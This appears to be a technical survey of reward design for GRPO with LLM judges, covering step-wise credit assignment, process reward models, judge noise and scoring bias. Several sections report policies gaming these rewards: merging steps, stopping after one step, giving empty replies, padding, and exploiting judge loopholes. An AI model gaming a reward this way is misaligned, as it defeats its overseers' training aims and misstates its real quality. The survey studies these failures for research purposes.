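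### Why long trajectories need more samples

The error tends to average out over many groups. A correct third step adds 0.2 to the score regardless of the other steps, so trajectories with a correct third step score higher on average. In the group above, the other four steps happened to hide this difference.

A simple model shows how many trajectories this takes. Suppose a trajectory has T steps, each right half the time and independent of the others, and let the score be the number of right steps. Getting one particular step right adds 1 to the score, while the other steps contribute random variation with a variance of (T − 1)/4. Now compare n trajectories in which that step is right with n in which it is wrong. Their average scores should differ by 1, with a standard error of √((T − 1)/2n). For the difference to be twice its standard error,

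n = 2(T − 1)

That means 8 of each kind for five-step trajectories and 98 for 50-step trajectories. The number of samples grows roughly in proportion to trajectory length.

Real steps depend on each other, so an early mistake often spoils what follows. This lowers the score further and makes the mistake easier to detect. But a policy seldom writes exactly the same step twice, so it has to learn from similar steps in other solutions. Averaging also can't help with a mistake that never lowers the judge's score, like most of the invented promises in Mohammadi's test.

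In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had another model judge every step in 1,000 of Qwen3-8B's solutions to math problems. Half of the solutions with a right answer contained at least one wrong step, and 18.2% of all the steps in these solutions were wrong. In solutions with a wrong answer, 49.9% of the steps were right.

The second figure probably overstates the loss. The judge had to assume that all previous steps were correct, so an accurate calculation from a wrong number counted as correct, and it isn't obvious that training should reinforce such steps. Xie and colleagues also sorted the solutions by their final answers, so the figures apply more closely to a reward based on the final answer than to a holistic score.

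### Attaching each criterion to a step

Xie and colleagues' method gives each step separate credit. The policy must start every step with a numbered heading. Each problem has a rubric with three kinds of items: reasoning that a solution should contain, mistakes it should avoid, and optional ideas that earn a bonus. GPT-5 wrote the rubrics after comparing right and wrong solutions to the same problem. For each item, the judge, gpt-oss-20b, marks whether the solution contains it and, if so, in which step.

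A program converts these verdicts into points. The required items share a total of 0.8, the mistakes −1 and the bonuses +1. It adds up the points at each step and compares the sum with the same-numbered step in the other attempts:

advantage in step k = answer advantage + (d_k − mean of d_k) / (standard deviation of d_k)

Here d_k is the number of points at step k. The mean and standard deviation are taken over the trajectories in the group that have a rubric item at that step. The answer advantage is the usual GRPO advantage, computed from a reward that depends mostly on the final answer and slightly on correct formatting.

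For example, suppose four of eight attempts have the right answer, and all eight include a required item worth 0.2 in step 3. One of the four correct attempts makes a listed mistake in that step, worth −1, so the step gets −0.8 points, compared with 0.2 in the other attempts. The second term in the formula is therefore −2.65. The right answer contributes +1, so the step's advantage is −1.65. The other steps in that attempt have an advantage of about +1 if their points match those of the other attempts. Training discourages the mistake while still reinforcing the rest of the solution.

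Xie and colleagues compared this method with one that used the same rubrics and judge but combined the points into a single reward per trajectory. These are the average scores on six math benchmarks:

| Policy | Answer reward | Rubric, one score per trajectory | Rubric, separate credit per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 67.26 | 68.96 | 72.53 |
| Qwen3-32B | 72.31 | 73.06 | 75.81 |

Dividing the credit among steps improved the results more than adding the rubric did. The step-wise method also normalizes the answer and rubric rewards separately, which could have helped. But a version for the 8B policy that merged the two rewards and still divided the credit among steps averaged 72.06, so most of the gain seems to come from dividing the credit. On four code benchmarks, the gain over a single rubric score was smaller, between 0.2 and 1.5 points.

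If finer credit reduces the number of samples needed, it should help most with long solutions. The 8B results fit this prediction. Across the six benchmarks, the correlation between the gain and the average number of steps was 0.91. Within one benchmark, Olympiad Bench, the gain grew from 0.7 points on the fifth of problems with the shortest solutions to 13.4 on the fifth with the longest.

The 32B gains don't consistently rise with the number of steps. Minerva Math, which had the fewest steps in that analysis (1.6 on average), gained 6.6 points, while AIME 2025, with 3.6, gained only 0.8. Harder problems also tend to have longer solutions. In addition, the 8B policy trained on a single rubric score often repeated itself, averaging 5,933 tokens on the longest fifth of Olympiad Bench, compared with 3,645 for the step-wise policy. Some of the step-wise policy's gain may therefore come from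 less repetition, though better credit assignment could be what reduces the repetition.

### How reliable are the step attributions?

Xie and colleagues measured judge noise by having the judge assess each of ten trajectories ten times. Its repeated verdicts on the rubric items agreed at a rate of 0.983, and its step attributions at 0.997. The sample is small, but the judge was very stable on it.

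The judge was more stable than accurate, so asking it again would mostly reproduce its errors. On 664 rubric items from 100 trajectories, it agreed with human annotators, two of the paper's authors, on 89.3% of the verdicts. When the judge and the annotators both named a step, they named the same one 80.7% of the time. If the two kinds of disagreement are independent, the judge matches the annotators on both verdict and step only about 72% of the time.

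Training still worked despite a fair amount of this. The step-wise method averaged 71.00 even with Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, as the judge, about two points more than training with a single rubric score from the larger judge.

Comparing steps across attempts by their number can introduce errors even when every attribution is right. One attempt may set up an equation in step 2 and another in step 3, so a step can look poor only because the equivalent work happened at a different step. If only two attempts have points at a given step and their totals differ, the formula gives one +1 and the other −1, however small the difference.

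### Tracing a verdict back to tokens

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Reward*, assign credit to individual tokens without dividing the response into steps. The judge reads a response and decides whether it meets a criterion. A backward pass, the calculation that normally adjusts a model's weights in training, then measures how sensitive the probability of that verdict is to each token in the response. For token t,

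b_t = g_t · e_t

where e_t is the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the judge, and g_t is the gradient of the verdict's log-probability with respect to that embedding. A softmax function turns the values of b_t into positive shares that add up to 1, and each token receives its share of the reward. The method then credits each token with its own reward plus the rewards of all later tokens, and normalizes these totals across the group.

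The judge was a frozen copy of the policy from before training. Grad2Reward beat the same kind of reward applied to whole responses by 0.4 to 5.4 points in all 24 comparisons, which covered three small policies, four sets of medical and scientific questions, and two test graders. The results are very consistent, though not independent, because both graders scored the same policies. On two medical tests, Grad2Reward also matched the ordinary method's results in fewer training steps, by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9, as one would expect if finer credit saves samples.

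Dividing the reward among tokens doesn't help if the shares are badly chosen. Zhang and colleagues tried two variants that used the size of the gradient but not its direction. Each did worse than the trained baseline from their main results on two of the four tests. Their table for these variants instead uses the untrained model as the baseline, which makes both look like clear improvements.

The gradient shows what influenced the verdict, which may not be what was right in the response. If an invented citation persuades the judge, its tokens could get a large share of the reward. The shares also can't be negative, so a wrong sentence in a response that meets a criterion gets a smaller reward, not a penalty, unless the criterion has a negative weight. Earlier tokens have more rewards still to come, so they tend to have higher advantages than later ones regardless of quality. This difference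 should cancel out over many samples, but it adds noise. The method also needs access to the judge's internal calculations, which rules out models available only through a company's interface.

### Process reward models

Training a process reward model to score individual steps usually requires a label for every step. People can write the labels, or researchers can continue the solution many times from each step and see how often it reaches the right answer.

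Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, trained such a model without either kind of label. They used the probabilities that a language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, assigns to a plus sign for a correct step and a minus sign for a wrong one. Suppose the probabilities of a plus after three steps are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. The plausibility of each position for the first mistake is then the product of the matching probabilities:

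| First mistake | Calculation | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Step 2 | 0.9 × 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Step 3 | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 | 0.50 |
| None | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 | 0.22 |

Step 3 is the most plausible position. Gadetsky and colleagues scored about 13 trajectories together so that the first, marked trajectories served as examples for the later ones. They then trained the process reward model to choose positions with high joint scores. The trained model processes one trajectory at a time.

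The baseline was the same language model scoring each trajectory separately. The trained model raised the F1 score, which combines accuracy on flawed and correct trajectories, from 49.8 to 58.3 on the easiest of four sets of math problems and from 26.6 to 39.8 on the hardest. But on the hardest set, it still located the first mistake in only 34% of flawed trajectories and accepted only 48% of correct ones. The baseline had to answer with a plus or minus immediately, so a judge that worked through each step first might have done better than both.

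The trained model was still useful as a reward. In these training runs, the return for a trajectory was approximately its lowest step score, so one bad step could outweigh several good ones. Average accuracy on three math benchmarks was higher than with an answer reward for all three policies:

| Policy | Answer reward | Unsupervised process reward |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 43.2 | 47.3 |
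| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.6 | 54.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.7 | 48.6 |

The last policy eventually learned to exploit the reward, so its result comes from a checkpoint saved before then. None of these comparisons includes a judge's overall score, so they don't show how much of the gain came from scoring steps separately.

Zhang and colleagues compared Grad2Reward with three supervised process reward models on six math benchmarks, and Grad2Reward was best or tied for best on five. For this test, they replaced the prompted judge with a model trained to score whole solutions. Two of the benchmarks are AIME exams with 30 problems each, so Grad2Reward's lead of 16.6% to 13.3% on one of them is a difference of one problem.

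### Scoring the steps and averaging them again

Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeekJudge*, built a judge for agents that operate computer programs by clicking and typing. It classifies every step and rates the whole trajectory on several scales, such as how much of the task the agent completed. A program turns these into a trajectory score S and a score s_k for each of the N steps, then combines them:

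R = S + (2/N) · (s_1 + … + s_N)

GRPO then gives every step in the trajectory the same advantage. The step scores can still help rank the attempts, but a harmful click in an otherwise good attempt gets the same credit as the useful clicks.

Wan and colleagues tested whether the step scores helped on tasks in Impress, a presentation program. Adding the average step score to the trajectory score raised test success from 33.6% to 38.8%. The standard deviation between repeated runs was about 2 points, so a gain of 5.2 points in one setting is promising but not conclusive.

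Another experiment kept the scores separate by adding twice each step's score to that step's own reward. Across two policies and three groups of tasks, test success fell in four of the six cases and rose in two. The changes ranged from −10.0 to +10.3 points and averaged −1.6, so keeping the scores separate gave no consistent benefit.

One plausible reason is that the judge is poor at finding wrong steps. On a benchmark with human labels, only 44.5% of the steps it marked as wrong were wrong, and it found only 33.1% of all the wrong steps. In a 20-step trajectory, an error of 1 in one step's score changes the averaged reward by only 0.1, but with separate credit it also changes that step's own reward by 2.

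Wan and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the other results make it less certain. Xie and colleagues still saw a gain with a much weaker judge, and Gadetsky and colleagues' process reward model often failed to locate mistakes. But the math rubrics listed exactly what the judge should look for, and the computer tasks had no such list. Wan and colleagues also compared each step with all the steps in the group, whereas Xie and colleagues compared it only with steps with the same number. Either difference could matter as much as the judge's accuracy.

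### The cost of extra judgments

The rubrics in the agreement check by Xie and colleagues averaged between six and seven items per trajectory. Judging a group of eight trajectories therefore takes about 53 verdicts, each with a step attribution, instead of eight overall scores. The judge can return all the verdicts for one trajectory in a single reply, so the number of calls need not increase. Grad2Reward, by contrast, judges each criterion separately and adds a backward pass whenever the response meets it.

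SeekJudge makes two calls for each step just to describe what happened, which comes to 480 calls for eight trajectories of 30 steps. Many of these can run while the agent waits for the computer to respond. Wan and colleagues found that this overlap reduced the overhead from 18.3 to 7.9 seconds per round of interaction.

### When the number of steps affects the reward

Step scores can also reward the policy for changing how many steps it writes. When Xie and colleagues removed the comparison with same-numbered steps, the policy learned to put its whole solution under the first heading, and its average score dropped from 72.53 to 56.76. Without that comparison, every token in a step receives all the points for the step, so merging five steps worth 0.2 each into one raises what each token receives from 0.2 to 1.0.

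The full method did not collapse in this way during its 200 training steps. But Xie and colleagues' formula can reward packing more work into a step, although they expect that doing so would make the credit coarser without raising the reward. If one of eight attempts completes four required items in its first step and the other seven complete one each, that first step gets a bonus of +2.65. If the attempt has only one step, the bonus applies to the entire solution.

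A reward based on the lowest step score favors short solutions, because each extra step is another chance for a low score. Qwen2.5-7B, trained on the unsupervised process reward, eventually learned to write one correct opening step and stop. When asked for a constant in the equation of a parabola, it wrote only that it would start with the two given points, and earned 0.98 out of 1. With a process reward model trained on human labels, policies learned to give empty or nearly empty replies, which earned about 0.65. Adding an answer reward on 10% of the problems did not reliably prevent either behavior.

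Averaging step scores can encourage padding. One wrong step among five gives an average of 0.8, but adding five easy, correct steps raises it to 0.9 without fixing the mistake. SeekJudge also rates how redundant a trajectory is, which should offset some of this incentive.

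## When do equal scores mean equal quality?

Jia and colleagues also doubted that two trajectories with the same score are equally good. Whether equal scores mean equal quality depends on where the scores come from. One judge may have scored the same trajectory twice, two attempts at one problem, or attempts at different problems, or two judges may have scored the same attempt. GRPO only compares attempts at the same problem, so a judge can do badly on some of the other comparisons and still provide a usable reward.

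### A model of the score

Suppose trajectory i is an attempt at problem p. A simple model of its score is

s_i = a_p + b_p · q_i + c_i + e_i

Here q_i is the quality of the trajectory. The offset a_p is how lenient or harsh the judge is on the whole problem, and the scale b_p, assumed to be positive, is how much the score rises with each unit of quality. The trajectory-specific bias c_i could be a bonus for padding or for an invented citation. The noise e_i changes each time the judge scores the trajectory. Real judges also round their scores and can't go above the maximum, but the model is good enough to show what can go wrong in each comparison:

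| Comparison | What can make the scores differ |
|---|---|
| One trajectory, scored twice by one judge | Noise |
| Two attempts at one problem | Quality, trajectory-specific bias and noise |
| Attempts at different problems | All of the above, plus the offset and scale |
| One trajectory, scored by two judges | Each judge's own offset, scale, bias and noise |

Equal scores don't guarantee equal quality, even for two attempts at the same problem. If b_p is 0.5, padding adds 0.1 to an attempt's score, and there is no noise, then a padded attempt with the same score as an unpadded one is 0.2 lower in quality.

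When GRPO subtracts the group mean, the offset disappears:

s_i − mean(s) = b_p · (q_i − mean(q)) + (c_i − mean(c)) + (e_i − mean(e))

If the judge's score is the only reward and has no bias or noise, dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale. The standard deviation of the scores is then b_p times that of the qualities, so the advantage is (q_i − mean(q)) / std(q), no matter how lenient the judge is or how widely it spreads its scores.

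Bias and noise remain after both steps. Their effect depends on their size relative to b_p times the differences in quality, so it also depends on the scale. If a judge scores good and bad reasoning within a narrow range and its errors stay the same size, the reward gets worse.

### When scores must be comparable across problems

The scale also matters when researchers add the judge's score to an answer reward at a fixed weight. Suppose the policy attempts each of two problems four times, covering every combination of right or wrong answer and good or bad reasoning. On problem A, the judge gives good reasoning 0.9 and bad reasoning 0.1, a spread of 0.8. On problem B, it gives them 0.82 and 0.78, a spread of 0.04. A right answer earns 1.

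| Attempt | Total on A | Advantage on A | Total on B | Advantage on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, good reasoning | 1.90 | +1.41 | 1.82 | +1.04 |
| Right answer, bad reasoning | 1.10 | +0.16 | 1.78 | +0.96 |
| Wrong answer, good reasoning | 0.90 | −0.16 | 0.82 | −0.96 |
| Wrong answer, bad reasoning | 0.10 | −1.41 | 0.78 | −1.04 |

If the judge's score were the only reward, good reasoning would get an advantage of +1 and bad reasoning −1 on both problems. With the answer reward added, good reasoning raises the advantage of a right answer by 1.25 on A but by only 0.08 on B. The judge has about 16 times as much influence on A, although its nominal weight is the same. This difference is reasonable if the attempts at B were almost equally well reasoned. But if the judge just uses a narrower range of scores for problems like B, the policy learns very little about reasoning from B.

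One remedy is to normalize the two rewards separately within each group and then add them. In the example, the advantages would then be +2, 0, 0 and −2 on both problems. Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, tested this when training agents to care for simulated dementia patients. With the same starting model, data and judge, normalizing the sum of the raw rewards gave an average caregiving score of 0.67, and normalizing each reward separately gave 0.74. Some of their rewards ran from 0 to 8 and others from 0 to 4 or from −3 to 3, so the raw sum probably weighted them poorly.

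However, separate normalization gives the judge full weight on problem B even if the spread of 0.04 is only noise. Song and colleagues also replaced each normalized reward with its rank in the group, rescaled to run from −1 to 1, which raised the caregiving score to 0.77. Ranking removes the offset, the scale and any other distortion that preserves the order, but it can't correct the order when bias or noise has put two attempts the wrong way round.

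Offsets matter again if an algorithm subtracts the mean of a whole batch of problems instead of each group's own mean. Suppose two attempts at a leniently graded problem score 0.9 and 0.8, and two attempts at a harshly graded one score 0.5 and 0.4. Normalized over all four, their advantages are +1.21, +0.73, −0.73 and −1.21. Training would reinforce the worse attempt at the first problem and discourage the better attempt at the second. Subtracting each group's mean and dividing by the batch's standard deviation avoids this mistake, but a problem whose scores have a spread of 0.8 would still have 20 times the influence of one with a spread of 0.04.

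Absolute scores matter most when researchers use a threshold to filter data, for example by keeping only trajectories that score at least 0.8. Such a filter favors problems on which the judge is lenient. Essay grading shows how large the errors can be. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 models graded 977 Portuguese essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of the essays passed under the human grades but failed under those of Amazon's Nova Lite, a harsh judge. Correcting for its average harshness, using 100 human-graded essays, reduced this to 10%, but another 16% of the essays now passed when they failed under the human grades. The human grades contain errors too, so some of these disagreements may not be errors by the judge.

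### Scores that depend on how the scale is written

A judge's scores can depend on details of the prompt that have nothing to do with the trajectory. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had five judges score responses from 1 to 5, with a description of what each score means. The standard prompt listed the descriptions from 1 up to 5. The variants listed them from 5 down to 1 or in random order, or replaced the numbers with letter grades or Roman numerals. Another variant added a reference answer labeled as worth 5. The table gives the percentage of scores that changed on one of their four benchmarks, which has 2,780 responses:

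| Judge | Descending order | Random order | Letter grades | Roman numerals | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.6 | 22.6 | 18.2 | 16.5 | 45.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.2 | 30.9 | 19.9 | 19.5 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.6 | 26.1 | 25.1 | 28.9 | 37.6 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 31.0 | 28.0 | 25.4 | 21.8 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.2 | 34.9 | 30.5 | 33.0 | 36.5 |

Changing only the order or labels moved individual scores up or down by an average of about 0.2 to 0.5 points. The overall distribution of scores stayed much the same for every judge except Qwen3-8B. The effect in the last column is harder to call a bias, because a model answer gives the judge useful information and generally made the scores more accurate. Reference answers labeled 1 to 4 are more worrying, because several judges then tended to give the response a score close to the reference's.

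Many scores can change without making the judge less accurate overall. Descending order changed 46.2% of Qwen3-8B's scores, yet their rank correlation with human scores rose slightly, from 0.51 to 0.52. In training, every trajectory is scored with the same prompt, so GRPO would cancel a shift that affected a whole group equally. But on a five-point scale, a small general shift toward leniency changes only the scores of responses near the boundary between two levels, which can create or break ties within a group.

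Li and colleagues did not measure how many scores would have changed if they had run the standard prompt again. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero, but a judge's scores can still vary between runs at that setting.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, added this missing comparison. They reversed the scale, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant very poor, and converted the scores back by subtracting them from 6. A judge that follows the descriptions should give the same converted score. They also ran the normal prompt twice, which gives a measure of how much the reversal matters beyond ordinary instability:

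deficit = agreement between two normal runs − agreement between a normal and a reversed run

On a set of news summaries, Gemma-4-31B and GPT-5.4 gave the same score after the reversal at similar rates (80.8% and 81.9% of cases), but the reversal affected Gemma more. Between two normal runs, Gemma gave the same score in 97.7% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 86.2%, so the reversal lowered agreement by about 17 points for Gemma and about 4 for GPT-5.4. Across seven judges and five benchmarks, agreement between two normal runs ranged from 64.3% to 97.7%. The reversal lowered agreement by more than 2 points in 30 of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, and in 25 of those the confidence interval for the drop was entirely above zero.

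The numbers themselves seem to influence the judges, apart from their described meanings. Nobody is likely to train a policy with a reversed scale, so we can't infer much from the size of the deficit about how wrong a normal reward is. The pattern across criteria may be more informative. For six of the seven judges, the deficit on the summaries was smallest for factual consistency, which a judge can check against the source text, and largest for coherence or relevance. Kim and colleagues suggest that judges rely more on the number when they have nothing external to check against, but they present this as a hypothesis, and GPT-5.4 did not fit it. If they are right, an overall score for reasoning quality would be especially vulnerable.

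Averaging a normal and a reversed score improved agreement with individual human ratings in 13 of 14 cases, but much of the benefit probably came from using two scores instead of one. Kim and colleagues also compared this mixed average with the average of two normal scores and the average of two reversed scores, in 20 combinations of judge and benchmark. The mixed average was not clearly better than both alternatives in any combination.

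### One trajectory, judged twice

Repeating the same call measures the noise term on its own. *The Coin Flip Judge?* scored each of 58 responses 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10. Differences between responses accounted for 58% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's scores and 77% in GPT-4.1-mini's, and the rest came from repetition. A typical response's scores had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. The two responses to each question differed by only 0.19 points on average for one judge and 0.36 for the other. If the noise is normally distributed, scoring two responses once each would put them in the wrong order about a third of the time when they are 0.36 points apart.

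These responses were deliberately close in quality and averaged more than 9 out of 10, so the judges had little real variation to detect. But the 58% and 77% include differences between questions, which GRPO would discard, so reliability within a group could be higher or lower than these figures.

Some judges are much steadier than others. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 94% of answers the same score in all three runs at temperature zero. In Haldar and Hockenmaier's *Rating Roulette* (2025), Qwen 3 was the steadiest judge on a set of chatbot conversations but gave the same judgment in all three runs only 61.3% of the time. On summaries, it was consistent about coherence and factual consistency but not about fluency, so stability also depends on what the judge assesses.

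*LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) contains the most relevant test for GRPO, because it has groups of eight outputs for the same input. A judge scored eight transcriptions of each of 39 tables, and scored each transcription three times. All three scores were identical for 68.6% of the outputs, but the rankings within each group barely agreed. Kendall's W, which is 1 when rankings are identical, averaged 0.362, while three unrelated rankings without ties would average about 0.33. The top-scoring output, or the set of outputs tied for the top score, was the same all three times for only 16 of the 39 tables.

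Ties can lower W, depending on how it is calculated, so the rankings may agree somewhat better than W indicates. They probably differed because the eight attempts at a table had similar scores, so a few changes were enough to reorder them. A judge can therefore score most individual outputs consistently and still give GRPO a nearly random ranking.

Averaging three scores for each trajectory divides the variance of the noise by three if the noise is independent, but it also triples the number of calls, from eight to 24 for a group of eight trajectories. Lowering the temperature can also reduce noise, and it requires no extra calls. Sunkavalli found that a temperature of 0.7 caused 38% to 100% of the variation between repeats, depending on the judge.

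Neither method removes a trajectory-specific bias. Temperature zero can hide an error by making it repeatable. If a judge gives 7 and 8 nearly equal probability, it will then output the same one every time, but this consistency doesn't make the score more accurate. In GRPO, the judge usually scores each trajectory only once, so a wrong score does the same harm in that update whether or not the judge would have repeated it.

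### What agreement between judges shows

Two judges can rank essays about equally well and still give them very different scores. Sunkavalli's 12 judges ranged from Llama 3.3-70B, which scored essays an average of 30 points above the human grades on a 1,000-point scale, to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored them 189 points below. Yet every judge's correlation with the human grades was between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation can't detect this kind of disagreement because adding the same number of points to all of a judge's scores doesn't change it.

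Each judge graded every essay three times, which let Sunkavalli divide the variation in scores by source. The essays were on eight set topics, so comparing essays on one topic is like comparing attempts at one problem.

| Source of variation | Share | Removed by subtracting one judge's mean for the topic? |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between essays on one topic | 56.7% | No |
| A judge's general severity | 16.7% | Yes |
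| A judge's particular reaction to an essay | 14.3% | No |
| Changes between repeats | 7.8% | No |
| Differences between topics | 3.5% | Yes |
| A judge's severity on a particular topic | 1.0% | Yes |

If one judge supplied all the rewards, GRPO would remove that judge's general severity, which is the largest source of disagreement between the judges. Of the variation left within a topic, about 72% would be differences between essays that the judges agree on, 18% would be specific to that judge, and 10% would be noise. The agreed share would probably be smaller in reinforcement learning. Sunkavalli selected essays from many students to cover a wide range of grades, whereas eight attempts by one policy may be much more alike.

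The 72% reflects biases the judges share as well as differences in quality. If all 12 judges overrate long essays, the calculation counts the extra points as a real difference between essays.

Song and colleagues report much closer agreement between judges. Two models from different companies, Qwen3.5-397B and DeepSeek-V3.2, used the same detailed checklists to score 2,000 trajectories from their trained caregiver agent, ten in each of 200 scenarios. The judges' total rewards had a rank correlation of 0.91 and differed by an average of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Song and colleagues conclude that the ranking used in their training would be much the same with a different judge.

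That conclusion needs a correlation within each scenario, but the reported one appears to pool all 2,000 trajectories. Two judges can agree on which scenarios are harder while disagreeing about the ten attempts at each one. Suppose 80% of the variation in each judge's rewards lies between scenarios, and the judges agree perfectly on that part. An overall ordinary correlation of 0.91 would then require a correlation of only 0.55 within scenarios. If the share were 91%, the correlation within scenarios could be zero. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* found shares in this range for medical and scientific questions, though the caregiving scenarios may differ.

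The checklists probably helped too, since they defined each item in detail. A single holistic score leaves more to the judge's own standards. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Claude Haiku 4.5 was highly consistent with itself, but its rank correlation with a second judge was only 0.60. Agreement also varies with the task. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public administration, three judges agreed more when rating the factual correctness of answers to questions than when rating the factual correctness of summaries. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.68 for the answers and 0.55 for the summaries.

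Even perfect agreement within a group wouldn't prove that the judges are right. Suppose two judges both overrate padding and score four attempts at one problem:

| Attempt | True quality | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Advantage from either judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padded, with a gap in the proof | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | +1.34 |
| Concise and sound | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | +0.45 |
| Concise, with several errors | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.45 |
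| Concise and worthless | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −1.34 |

Both judges rank the attempts in the same order, and using either judge's score as the only reward gives the same advantages. But a threshold of 0.7 would keep two attempts under Judge 1 and none under Judge 2, so their scores are not interchangeable as absolute grades. Both judges score the padded attempt above the better one. A third judge that did the same wouldn't expose the mistake, but trusted human scores or a controlled test of padding could.

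## What does a policy learn from a biased score?

A judge that slightly overrates padded answers may still be good enough to compare two finished models. If both models pad about equally, the extra points cancel, and if one pads more, the error is no larger than the judge's bonus for padding. In training, the same judge scores eight attempts at every problem and GRPO makes the overrated ones more likely, so the policy pads a little more in its next attempts. If this bias acts in the same direction for hundreds of steps, it can change the policy a great deal.

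### How much of the gain is bias?

Suppose a judge's score is s = q + b, where q is the quality of an attempt and b is the bonus or penalty for something irrelevant, such as padding. This leaves out noise and differences between problems. If q and b are independent and normally distributed, and training favors attempts with high scores, bias accounts for this share of the gain in score:

bias share = variance of b / (variance of q + variance of b)

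With a quality variance of 1 and a bias variance of 0.25, bias accounts for 20% of the variance in scores. An attempt that scores one point above average is typically 0.8 points better and 0.2 points more overrated. Later in training, the attempts may become similar in quality but still differ in length and style. If the quality variance falls to 0.25, bias's share rises to 50%.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation also makes the pull toward bias stronger in absolute terms. On average, the product of an attempt's advantage and its bias is the variance of b divided by the standard deviation of s, and the same formula holds for quality:

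| Variance of quality | Variance of bias | Pull toward quality | Pull toward bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The judge is equally biased in both rows, but the policy moves toward the bias over 50% faster in the second.

Quality still improves in this example because q and b are independent. If a policy pads mainly to cover gaps in its reasoning, the overrated attempts will tend to be the worse ones. Favoring high scores then lowers quality if the standard deviation of bias, multiplied by the size of its negative correlation with quality, exceeds the standard deviation of quality. With standard deviations of 0.5 for bias and 0.3 for quality and a correlation of −0.8, the product is 0.4, which exceeds 0.3, so the judge's scores rise while the policy gets worse. This can only happen when bias varies more than quality, which is more likely once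 the attempts have become similar in quality.

### Which flaws does training find?

A policy can't learn to exploit a flaw in the judge until it produces something that triggers the flaw. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied this with judges that compare a policy's answer to a math problem with the correct answer. These judges sometimes accept worthless replies that contain no answer. For each kind of worthless reply, Lyu and colleagues calculated its *exposure*, the expected number of rewards it earns per training step:

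exposure = responses per step × share the policy writes × share the judge accepts

With 256 responses per step, a reply that the policy writes 2% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time earns about three rewards per step on average. A reply that the policy writes 0.3% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of the time earns only about 0.7.

The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost never wrote such replies on its own. Only 19 of its 174,760 responses matched any of the 14 kinds in the study, so Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned it on data that included the replies at various rates, then trained it for 300 GRPO steps with one of seven judges. A worthless reply spread through the policy's output in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first reply to spread had the highest exposure in all 12 of those runs, but it was the one the judge accepted most often in only 6.

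A judge's general accuracy was a poor guide to its safety as a reward. The study included one judge and a version of it that its developers had fine-tuned to check answers. The fine-tuned version was more accurate on ordinary answers (0.979 against 0.933), but on hard problems the policy exploited it in all three runs and exploited the original in only one. The policy never exploited a judge on easy problems, where an accepted reply earned a much smaller advantage because most of the other attempts in its group also earned the reward.

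Without the added training data, none of the three control runs showed any exploitation within 300 steps, so a judge can have serious flaws that a policy doesn't exploit for a long time. A bias toward length or formatting can affect training sooner. Attempts at a problem nearly always differ in length, so a judge that prefers longer ones can begin rewarding length at the first step.

### Reasoning and non-reasoning judges

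Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained judges and then trained policies on those judges' scores. They treated the scores of a large reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, as the truth. It scored responses to general chat requests on a scale from 0 to 9, and they used about 164,000 of these scores to train smaller judges built from Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

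The non-reasoning judges learned to output a score directly. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning and score, then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded scores close to the reference judge's. Liu and colleagues then used the judges to train three policies (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) for up to 1,200 GRPO steps with groups of eight. The reward was the judge's expected score.

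The training judge and the reference judge both periodically scored the policy's responses to 1,000 new requests. If the policy learns behavior that the reference judge scores highly, both scores should rise. If it exploits mistakes that only the smaller training judge makes, that judge's score will rise while the reference judge's falls.

Most policies trained with non-reasoning judges eventually earned the maximum score from the training judge, but their scores from the reference judge rose at first and then fell. A larger training judge delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but even the 14B judge didn't prevent the fall, and neither did a penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

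The reference judge's scores for policies trained with the 4B and 8B reasoning judges kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The table shows each judge's agreement with the reference judge before policy training (Krippendorff's alpha × 100) and the reference judge's ratings of the policies trained with that judge.

| Judge used for training | Agreement | Policies, according to the reference judge |
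|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Improved, then got worse |
| 4B, imitated reasoning | 85.9 | Reached high scores |
| 8B, imitated reasoning | 89.3 | Reached high scores |
| 8B, reasoning without imitation | 86.0 | Never reached high scores |
| 8B, imitated brief reasoning | 79.9 | Showed severe reward hacking |

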